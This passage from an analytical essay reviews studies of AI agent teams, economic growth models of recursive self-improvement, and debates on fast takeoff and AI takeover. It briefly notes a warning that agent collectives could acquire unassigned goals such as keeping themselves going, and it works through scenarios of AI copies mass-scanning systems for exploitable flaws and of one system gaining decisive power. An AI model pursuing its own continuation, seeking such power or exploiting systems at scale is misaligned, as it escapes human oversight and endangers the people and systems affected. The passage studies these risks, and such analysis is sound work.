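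The total cost was still about eight and a half times that of one run. Lee and colleagues did not give a single agent the same budget, so the gain shows that eight attempts contain useful information but does not show that eight agents are more efficient than one.

### Training agents to communicate

Most teams of AI agents so far have used existing models that were instructed to cooperate but given no extra training for it. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to pass information between agents working on the same problem.

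After an agent has done a set amount of work, this model condenses the log into a short note about what the agent has established, tried or ruled out. Teammates can see the note and ask for details from the original log. The researchers first trained the model on examples from a stronger model, then rewarded it when its messages helped the team succeed. They didn't change the agents.

Trained two-agent teams worked on web research and difficult academic questions. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, they averaged 54.4 across three sets of tasks, compared with 48.5 and 49.0 for two other, more conventional kinds of team and 45.2 for a single agent. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the trained teams scored 65.0, the conventional teams 57.3 and 57.6, and a single agent 56.0.

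On the academic questions, the untrained teams of Qwen agents scored 31.5% and 32.2%, slightly below a single agent's 34.0%, while the trained system scored 41.0%. With only 200 questions, the difference of two or three points between the untrained teams and the single agent could easily be chance. The trained system's lead of about nine points over the untrained teams is harder to attribute to chance.

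A single agent had only half the budget of a two-agent team, so it is fairer to compare the teams with each other. Hu and colleagues changed both the training and the way agents communicated. Their agents exchanged findings directly during the work, while the other teams relied on a central agent. The results suggest that current teams could communicate better, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from training.

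### Three thousand facts for one proof

When an argument is too long for any one agent to keep track of, agents need to do more than vote and share tips. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics system that builds such arguments in pieces. One agent plans the search, three to nine workers try to prove smaller claims, and a separate checker decides whether each proof is correct.

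The system stores each accepted claim in a shared record called a fact graph, along with the claim's proof and the earlier claims it relies on. A worker can search the graph and read only what it needs. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it. The checker is a language model, so it can make mistakes, but Liu, Gao and colleagues found only a handful, and human experts reviewed every finished paper.

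The largest project was about matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence between vectors. Seven workers spent about five days on it and produced 3,157 verified facts. The final theorem relied on 664 of them, in chains up to 54 facts long. Many of the others came from different approaches. Parallel searches produce unused work like this when nobody knows which approach will succeed. In another project, the final proof used only about ten of 687 facts.

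An earlier system, Rethlas, followed one line of reasoning at a time and failed at the matroid problem in all three attempts, although its worker and checker used the same models as those in Danus. Liu, Gao and colleagues credit the difference to better orchestration. But they don't say that the two systems used equal computing power, and Danus also had a planner that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could consult GPT-5.5-pro up to once an hour. GPT-5.5-pro failed to solve the problem when asked directly, but its advice may still have helped.

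People also helped, to varying degrees. In the matroid project, they pointed out that the system had proved a weaker result than the problem required, and it then proved the full one. In a geometry project, Danus divided the problem into five classes and solved three, but needed an expert's suggestion to solve the other two. It needed no mathematical help to prove a conjecture about how fast a sequence of numbers grows, which took five workers about 90 minutes.

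Liu, Gao and colleagues say that adding workers can help to find a route to a proof if one is within reach. If the problem needs an idea that none of the workers would propose, a larger team only collects shallow results and repeats itself. Doubling Danus's speed would also have saved little time overall, because experts often needed a week or two to review results that it had produced in a day or two.

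### Thousands of agents

Much larger groups have worked on a single problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) relays OpenAI's report of a mathematical proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens, or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent.

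The run shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one difficult result, but not how much each added or whether a thousand agents could have found the proof in the same time. Sunehag argues that a collective can achieve more than any of its members and still need more total work than one system with the same combined resources. Some of that work goes into setting up and running the organisation.

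Sunehag warns that organising can also give a group of agents shared commitments and goals that its users never assigned, including keeping the group itself going.

### Why the results conflict

Two of the studies used the same set of web-research questions, BrowseComp-Plus, and reached opposite results. Kim and colleagues found that independent teams answered about a third fewer questions correctly than a single agent. Lee and colleagues found that eight independent runs of GLM-4.7-Flash raised the success rate from 49% to 71%.

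Both results can be right. Kim and colleagues divided one agent's budget among the team, while Lee and colleagues gave each of the eight agents a full budget. The teams also combined their answers differently. One joined them together, and the other had an agent search the logs for evidence. Comparisons with the same total budget are more useful to someone choosing between one agent and a team on a fixed budget, while those that give every agent a full budget are more useful to someone with spare computers who wants the best possible answer.

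| Study | Team | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Usually up to four agents | Stated to equal one agent's |
| Wang and colleagues | Teams of various sizes, up to 100 agents in total | Same number of agents and hours for each arrangement |
| Lee and colleagues | Eight separate agents and one that combines their work | About 8.5 times one agent's |
| Hu and colleagues | Two agents and a trained communication model | At least twice one agent's |
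| Liu, Gao and colleagues | Planner, checker and three to nine workers | Not stated to match the earlier system's |

The size of the token budget matters too. If four agents each need 500 tokens to learn what the others are doing, that takes up more than 40% of a 4,800-token budget, but it would hardly affect a twelve-hour project. Results from short tasks therefore overstate the share of the budget that coordination would use in long ones.

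The studies also seem to disagree about managers. Centralised teams did best at financial research, and Danus has a planner, but Wang and colleagues' teams of ten did worse on all three tasks tested when they were given a manager. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers in the managed teams could not communicate with one another, so they had to wait for the manager to read their reports and pass on anything useful. Danus's planner also assigns work, but its workers can read one another's results in the fact graph. The managed teams may have done worse because all information had to go through one agent, much as it did with Williamson's overloaded executive.

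Finally, some tasks divide more easily than others. Financial research splits into separate questions, and in a search for the fastest program, each agent can try a different design. Proofs have long chains of dependent steps, but different workers can still look for different steps. Crafting a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide in any of these ways.

### Why weak teamwork may not last

Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed budget puts a hard limit on team size. They estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 turns for a team of ten, so that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left for reasoning. But they fitted this curve to the averages of a few kinds of team that communicate in very different ways. In their test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The teams of ten in the study by Wang and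 colleagues also did well, with far more computing power and a forum that members could read when they wanted. The limit may reflect small budgets and constant discussion more than it reflects AI agents in general.

Current teams also have room for improvement. Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every model instead of tuning them for each, and their agents could exchange only text. They suggest that sharing models' internal states directly could change how performance grows with team size. Hu and colleagues improved teamwork without changing the agents, and training them to cooperate might achieve more.

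But better models will not necessarily make teams more useful. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams still clearly helped on hard tasks. They gained less on tasks that were easy for the model, because a few agents working separately could already reach the top score. As single agents improve, researchers will need harder tasks to test whether coordination has improved too.

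Some work will never divide well. Whatever future models can do, an agent making the Minecraft wall will still need the recipe before the stone, but a team with better organising ability would give the whole job to one agent.

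## How organising ability enters growth models of AI takeoff

Better teamwork among AI agents would matter most if the agents were doing AI research, because their results would improve the next generation of agents. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Premise 4 of the argument for escape, that better organisation could drive a fast takeoff or give one system decisive power, relies on it. Economists have an equation for the speed of research that can be used to quantify the fast-takeoff part of this premise.

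Arguments for a fast takeoff often start by counting researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. How much this would speed up research depends partly on how well very many researchers can work at the same time.

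### The research equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its usual form, the growth rate of a technology is

*g* = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

Here *A* is the level of the technology, *R* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. For AI software, *A* can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much computing power to reach the same performance.

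The exponent *λ* expresses the parallel penalty. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress 74% faster, and if it is 0.5, only 41% faster. A million researchers working at once make progress a million times as fast as one researcher when *λ* is 1, about 63,000 times as fast when it is 0.8, and 1,000 times as fast when it is 0.5. An AI company that replaced 1,000 people with a million equally good AI copies would speed up its research about 250 times if *λ* were 0.8 and about 32 times if it were 0.5.

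The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology improves. If *β* is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before.

### When better software means more researchers

Better AI software, unlike better products in ordinary industries, might create more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of a more efficient model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. At first, a single system takes two months to write the two papers needed to double its efficiency. The chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling needs three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the one after that needs four and a half, the four systems then running finish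 it in about five weeks. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so if this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite within eight months.

If each doubling needed three times as many papers as the last, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress would slow.

The example leaves out the parallel penalty, which can reverse the result even in the fast case, where each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of systems raises their output by only 41%, less than the 50% needed, so progress slows. If *λ* is 0.8, their output rises by 74%, so progress still accelerates.

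The general condition follows from the research equation. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*, then *R*^*λ* is proportional to *A*^*λ*, and the growth rate is

*g* = constant × *A*^*λ* / *A*^*β* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if *λ* is smaller. Suppose *β* is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. With *λ* at 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes a year. With *λ* at 0.8, each takes about 13% less time, and the eleventh takes six weeks. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than four years, which no real system could achieve. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

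A weak escape from human limits could therefore be enough to turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. When *λ* is 0.8, each added copy still lowers output per copy, so this change doesn't need an escape in the middle sense, unlike the change in the model by Imas and colleagues. In the slow version of the papers example, though, *β* is about 1.6, and progress could accelerate only if *λ* were higher than that, which would take an escape in the middle sense.

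### Which part of the penalty organisation could remove

Treating *λ* as a measure of organising ability is an interpretation, because the equation doesn't specify why each extra researcher adds less than the last. Eth and Davidson make the connection in a footnote. They expect this penalty, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, to be smaller for AI systems than for people because copies could share databases and would coordinate more easily, but they offer no measurement.

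Some of the penalty comes from duplicated work, which good organisation can prevent. Suppose a hundred ideas are worth testing and each test takes one researcher a week. If a hundred researchers each pick an idea at random, they will test only about 63 different ideas in the first week. A coordinator who gave each researcher a different idea would get all hundred tested. Copies of one model may need such a coordinator more than people do, since they are likely to favour the same ideas.

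If a result takes a week to arrive, neither a coordinator nor another 900 researchers could produce it sooner. This part of the penalty on larger workforces comes from steps that have to wait for earlier results, as in Amdahl's law. Larger workforces also have to try less promising ideas, because someone is already working on the best ones. Organisation can improve the order in which ideas are tried, but it can't make the weaker ideas as good as the best.

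The example also shows that *λ* can change as a workforce grows. With a perfect coordinator, the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first, but the hundred-and-first adds nothing. Takeoff models usually assume a constant *λ*. If *λ* falls once there are more copies than useful projects, a value that fits a few thousand researchers will greatly overstate what a million could do.

### What past research reveals

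It is hard to measure *λ* and *β* separately. When a technology grows at a steady rate, the growing workforce must exactly make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This means that

*λ* × growth of *R* = *β* × growth of *A*,

so dividing the growth of the technology by the growth of research effort gives *λ*/*β*. Eth and Davidson call this ratio *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, which is the same condition as *λ* > *β*.

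A value of 1.4 for *r* could mean that *λ* is 0.5 and *β* about 0.36, or that *λ* is 0.8 and *β* about 0.57. If well-organised copies replaced people and had no parallel penalty, *r* would rise to 2.8 in the first case but only to 1.75 in the second. AI organisation could therefore add most where the parallel penalty among human researchers has been largest.

The best-known study of whether ideas get harder to find is by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study found that steady progress needs ever-growing research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so *β* is clearly above zero. *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft post by Cunningham, adds that the study found a low ratio of productivity growth to research growth, not a falling one. If the ratio holds, multiplying growth in research effort by twenty would also multiply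 productivity growth by twenty.

Research seems to yield more in software than in most fields. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of *r* from the research group Epoch AI: 1.4 for computer vision (with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, they guess that *r* for AI software is between 1 and 4.

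These estimates have serious weaknesses. For computer vision, Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published relevant papers, which ignores changes in how skilled they were or how much they worked. It also measured the efficiency of training a model, while the number of copies depends on the efficiency of running one. Most importantly, researchers were getting more computing power throughout the period. If that drove much of the progress, the estimates overstate how much the researchers contributed, and adding AI researchers without more chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

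### When experiments need chips

AI researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model. If a company's chips can run only a thousand useful experiments at once, a million researchers may mostly be waiting their turn. But they might choose and design the experiments so well that they need far fewer.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the condition for accelerating growth depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. They measure this by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-conscious company uses *σ*% more computing power per researcher. The table gives their conditions for a fixed amount of computing power, in the notation used here.

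| Elasticity *σ* | Condition for explosive growth | What a higher *λ* can do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* > *β* | Decide whether growth accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | *αλ* > *β*, where *α* is the weight of thinking in research | The same, but its effect is smaller |
| Below 1 | *β* < 0, so ideas get easier to find | Speed up research for a while, but not make it explosive |

The middle row changes the result of the earlier example. If thinking and computing power have equal weight, *α* is 0.5, and with *β* at 0.6 even a perfect *λ* of 1 isn't enough to meet the condition. In the bottom row, *λ* makes no difference to the condition. Better organisation might still help there if it let companies replace large experiments with careful reasoning and small experiments, which would change *σ* itself.

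Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated all computing power alike, *σ* was 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace chips quite easily. When they counted how many experiments of nearly the size of a leading model a company could afford, *σ* was −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

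The data are not good enough to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used to train its models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Both estimates could be badly off if the fraction changed over the years, though a wrong but constant fraction would make little difference. In one check, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1, although they describe their results as similar under every check they tried.

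The disagreement is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But some discoveries may not show up at a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, so new algorithms might bring limited benefits until there are more chips to run them on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the evidence on computing power is mixed.

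### How much a better λ would change

A takeoff model from the research organisation Forethought uses the middle value, *σ* = 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster. Their central values are 0.6 for *λ*, 0.5 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*. They say they know of no good evidence for the value of *λ*.

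On these values, thinking 30 times faster speeds up software progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8 times, because they have to work in parallel. Together, the two changes speed it up about 15 times. Perfect organisation would raise the gain from extra researchers from 2.8 to 5.5 times and the total to 30 times, doubling the initial speed-up.

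Organisation has a larger effect on what happens next. With computing power included, *r* is *αλ*/*β*, or 1.2 on the central values. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* then falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, about 44 doublings away on their central estimate. The table shows the results of their formulas when only *λ* changes.

| *λ* | Initial speed-up | *r* at the start | Doublings before progress begins to slow |
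|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 2.0 | 22 |

Seven doublings improve software 128-fold, and sixteen improve it about 65,000-fold. On these assumptions, organising ability affects how long progress accelerates far more than it affects its initial speed.

The table holds *β* fixed to represent a real change in how researchers work together. Someone who only revised their guess about human researchers' *λ* would have to revise *β* too, because past data constrain their ratio. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* comes from such a ratio. They start from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to 4 to allow for improvements it misses, then lower it to 1.2 because computing power would be fixed and software would be nearing its limits. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the adjustments affect the estimate more than the data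 do.

Coordination also affects how much AI can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess that large teams of AI systems could learn 3 to 10 times more efficiently by communicating in richer forms than language. Overall, they see about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

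Some research tasks may still need people, however well the AI copies cooperate, and this would slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power and how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Better teamwork would plausibly help with the first, but it would do little for a million copies waiting for one person's decision.

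The other delay is between finding an improvement and having a better AI researcher. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the time a company needs to evaluate, train and deploy the next system. Training runs can take months. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains for shorter runs instead of better models. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their growth model, the results barely changed.

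### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating if the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

They assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. That makes *r* equal to 1, so each tripling of efficiency has to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

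The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, so the true figure is probably even lower. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

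The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. That figure would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%, so the reported 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

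The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise reports that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

Better organisation would lower the threshold by raising *r*. If *λ* is now 0.5 and well-coordinated copies raised it to 0.8 without changing *β*, each point would need to raise research productivity by only about 10%. The engineers' figure would then be almost enough. But nobody has measured *λ* for teams of AI researchers, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the result is to *λ*.

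Growth could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, because AI helps most where it is easy to check whether a change worked.

If better AI earns more revenue, companies can buy more chips for experiments and training, which could keep the loop going when software alone could not. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues published a general theory of such connected loops in April 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports their finding that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion despite bottlenecks. But Cunningham and colleagues expect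 these larger loops to be slower than the software loop because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

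## What takeoff and risk arguments assume about organisation

Growth models express the effect of organisation as a single number. Older arguments about takeoff state their assumptions about organisation in words, often in passing. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". By that definition, an AI system has to outperform billions of people organised as they are now, and how hard that would be depends partly on how well they are organised.

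### One mind against many people

Yudkowsky (2013) thinks people are organised very badly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he gives the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong players advised them. The group played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months.

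Yudkowsky's explanation is that people can share their thinking only through speech. If the voters had been copies of an AI, they could have given the best player's skill to everyone. One copy could also have analysed a position and passed its whole state of mind to a hundred others, each exploring a different continuation.

The game is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledges. Many voters were too unskilled to contribute much, and he later learned that Kasparov had been reading the group's online discussions. Majority voting is also a poor way to use expert knowledge, as the tests of voting language models showed.

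Yudkowsky claims more broadly that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He accepts that AI systems would not scale much better than human scientists do if the cause is that problems are getting harder, or that discoveries have to build on one another in sequence. But if the cause is bureaucracy, or older scientists who never change their minds, a single AI system spread over more hardware might avoid it.

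He thinks the human causes are more plausible. He suggests, for example, that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes" who feel allowed to do important work, which would explain why a ten-person startup can seem as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. He admits that this mechanism is not very convincing and that the sociology of science is not his field. His case for premise 1, that the limits on organisations come from human minds, therefore rests largely on a judgement about why science scales poorly. The parallel penalty in growth models cannot show whether that judgement is right, because it combines all these causes.

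Yudkowsky also argues that humanity applies very little of its brainpower to any one problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 works on AI research, spends a quarter of all the hours in a week on it, and duplicates other people's work half the time. Eight billion people would then contribute as much as 100,000 who worked without pause or duplication. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why he thinks a well-funded project might match humanity's effort on one problem.

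The copies would have inefficiencies too. Yudkowsky credits Hanson with the rule that anyone who lists obstacles for people should ask whether AIs would face similar ones. If half the copies had to earn money for electricity and half of the others' work was duplicated, the project would need 400,000 copies instead of 100,000.

A fast enough mind could avoid much of this coordination. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* estimates how fast a machine might think on existing chips. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if one neural signal took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a machine could think about 10,000 times faster than a person and do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. The estimate is about what is physically possible and doesn't predict the speed of any particular AI system.

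Yudkowsky expects a very large escape in the weak sense. His argument does not require output per member to keep rising, because he expects an AI system to improve its own algorithms and spread over more hardware while remaining one mind. He rejects escape in the strong sense because even the smartest system would eventually run out of matter and energy and could not expand faster than light.

### Many parties sharing parts

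*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, mostly from 2008, in which they argued about whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the others. Hanson doubted it would, but he agreed that AI could transform the economy and guessed that an economy of digital workers could double in a week to a month.

He distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many smaller features and pieces of knowledge that make it useful). If most progress comes from content, developers gain by adopting common standards and sharing improvements. Even a brilliant team starting from scratch would struggle to compete with a large community that shares its work.

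One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team seemed ideally placed to keep improving itself, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

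In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Land in New York is valuable because many people and businesses there benefit from being near one another, but nobody fully understands how the arrangement works. A planner with one brilliant theory could not suddenly design a city worth many times more, because success depends on getting many details right. He expected minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

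Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team failed to take off because its results did not feed back strongly enough into its own abilities. Better software did not improve the team's brains, whereas an AI system could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He also expected that AI systems with different designs would have difficulty exchanging what they had learned. If two systems represented an apple in different ways, learning about apples from scratch might be easier for each than translating the other's knowledge.

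The evidence since then is mixed. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that shared improvements had clearly sped up progress in open-source chess programs, and that this and Hanson's arguments had made him take the shared scenario more seriously. Language models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, surpassed all human players after three days of playing only against itself, using no human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so self-play may achieve less in fields where results can't be scored automatically.

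Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again before an audience in 2011. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports that they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the result reflected little on him, because the side with the more unusual view generally gains votes in such debates.

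Hanson's argument is compatible with a weak escape, and even with a middle escape by the AI economy as a whole. But he denies that one organisation would keep most of the gains. A firm with a million well-coordinated copies would have no decisive advantage if its rivals could soon run a million of their own.

### From a collective to one mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that the difference between one mind and many is a matter of degree. If the members of a collective become more and more integrated, they may eventually form a single intellect. Yudkowsky likewise counts a well-coordinated group as one "agency", because people affected by its decisions might not care whether a hundred minds or one had made them.

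In Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply most of the effort at first, but once the system does, each improvement also increases the effort available for the next.

The argument assumes that a more capable system can turn its extra capacity into useful effort. A large parallel penalty would waste much of that capacity.

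No copy of an AI could read everything that a million other copies produced, but a unified mind may not need that much sharing. Yudkowsky gives round figures of 100 billion neurons in the human brain and about a thousand connections for each, so each neuron connects directly to only a tiny fraction of the others. Copies of an AI might also act as one mind if they knew which information to pass on. Yudkowsky considers whether limited bandwidth would force any very large machine intelligence to split into parts with their own local goals. He thinks limited bandwidth alone would not give the parts selfish goals, since neurons and the members of an insect colony cooperate without selfish conflict.

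Bostrom's unified collective would be a weak escape from the limits of human-scale reasoning. His argument about power does not require a middle escape, because one project could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, even if its output per copy had stopped rising.

### Civilisation as the superintelligence

Some sceptics of a sudden takeoff point out that organisations already surpass individual people. A large company can design an aircraft that no employee fully understands. It also spends money to become more capable by hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research. If superhuman intelligence means pursuing goals far better than a person could, companies and governments may already have it, and some may have goals that harm people.

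On this view, organisations escaped the limits of a single person long ago, in a weak sense. But they have not improved themselves without limit. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow. Profit is an imperfect measure of what employees produce, but the finding does not suggest that large companies are about to pull far ahead of the rest.

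François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, took a related view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence resides mostly in civilisation, including its books, computers and institutions, and that no single person could build an AI system more intelligent than people. He thought civilisation's progress had been roughly linear, even though it has been improving itself for a long time. He also expected communication to slow progress, because smarter parts of a brain would be harder to coordinate.

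Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He asked why this brake had not prevented people from becoming much more intelligent than chimpanzees. He also objected that the world economy has grown exponentially. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, likes Chollet's picture of civilisation as an extension of the brain but argues that civilisation's progress has already been exponential.

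Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's view that scientific progress has been about linear for decades, but blames human bureaucracy. AI systems could escape the constraint Chollet describes if Yudkowsky is right, but a constraint that comes from the structure of research would still hold back faster and more loyal researchers.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) doubts that intelligence can be ranked on one scale. He points out that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns, far more than people could. He expects AI systems to exceed people at many kinds of thinking, but he doesn't expect any single system to do everything better, because every design involves trade-offs. He also asks how we know that people are not already close to the maximum.

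Kelly's point about trade-offs may make organisation more important. He notes that machines can outdo people at running, lifting and precise cutting, although no single machine beats the average person at everything. A company that owned all those machines would not need one that could do everything. Similarly, a group of specialised AI systems could be powerful if someone coordinated them well, even if none of them had general superhuman intelligence.

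Kelly rejects escape in the strong sense. He also doubts a general escape in the weak sense, though he accepts weak escapes in particular kinds of thinking. On Chollet's argument, civilisation could keep rising above earlier limits, but no single AI system would do so explosively. Escape in the middle sense is also unlikely on his argument, because communication would slow a larger or more capable system.

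The main reply to all these sceptics is that an organisation of AI systems could improve its members as well as its procedures, whereas a company can reorganise its departments but cannot redesign its employees. The past limits of human organisations are therefore poor evidence about how far such an organisation could go, although its tasks would still limit it.

### A large firm with no gain per copy

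The other half of premise 4 is that one system would gain decisive power, which fast growth would not by itself provide. Here Yudkowsky and Soares rely on conquerors such as the Spanish conquistadors, who had only modest advantages and much the same brains as the people they defeated. An AI system also would not need unlimited abilities to be dangerous. Yudkowsky gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone nearby.

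Technology and planning were only part of why the conquistadors won. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of Indigenous allies against the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. An AI system might also need allies, and recruiting people takes a different kind of organising ability from coordinating copies of one system. Many groups with modest advantages never conquered anyone, so a few striking cases do not show how often such advantages are enough.

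Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI system, each as capable as a skilled engineer. The copies coordinate no better than people, so they work alone or in small teams, and adding more copies does not make any of them more productive. They still do as much work as 420,000 engineers with a 40-hour week, because they work all 168 hours of the week.

Suppose someone uses 100,000 copies of an AI system to look for security flaws in a million computer systems. If each check takes an hour, the copies finish in ten hours. A hundred people working eight hours a day would need 1,250 working days, or about five years. If one system in a thousand has a flaw that a copy can exploit, the copies find a thousand systems they can break into. The only coordination they need is a list that assigns each system to one copy.

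Some catastrophes therefore do not require escape in the middle sense. Harm depends on the total amount of work, the ability of the workers and what they can reach, so a large workforce can be dangerous even when output per copy is flat. Controlling a country for years is much harder than damaging it, because a ruler has to keep supplies moving, respond to opposition and persuade or force people to cooperate. Weak coordination could make all of that fail.

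Size alone does not make an organisation dangerous either. Some companies employ more than 100,000 people without threatening to take over the world, partly because employees can refuse an order or report a crime. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. A conspiracy of a thousand people would have a 37% chance of staying secret for the year, and one of ten thousand about a 1 in 20,000 chance.

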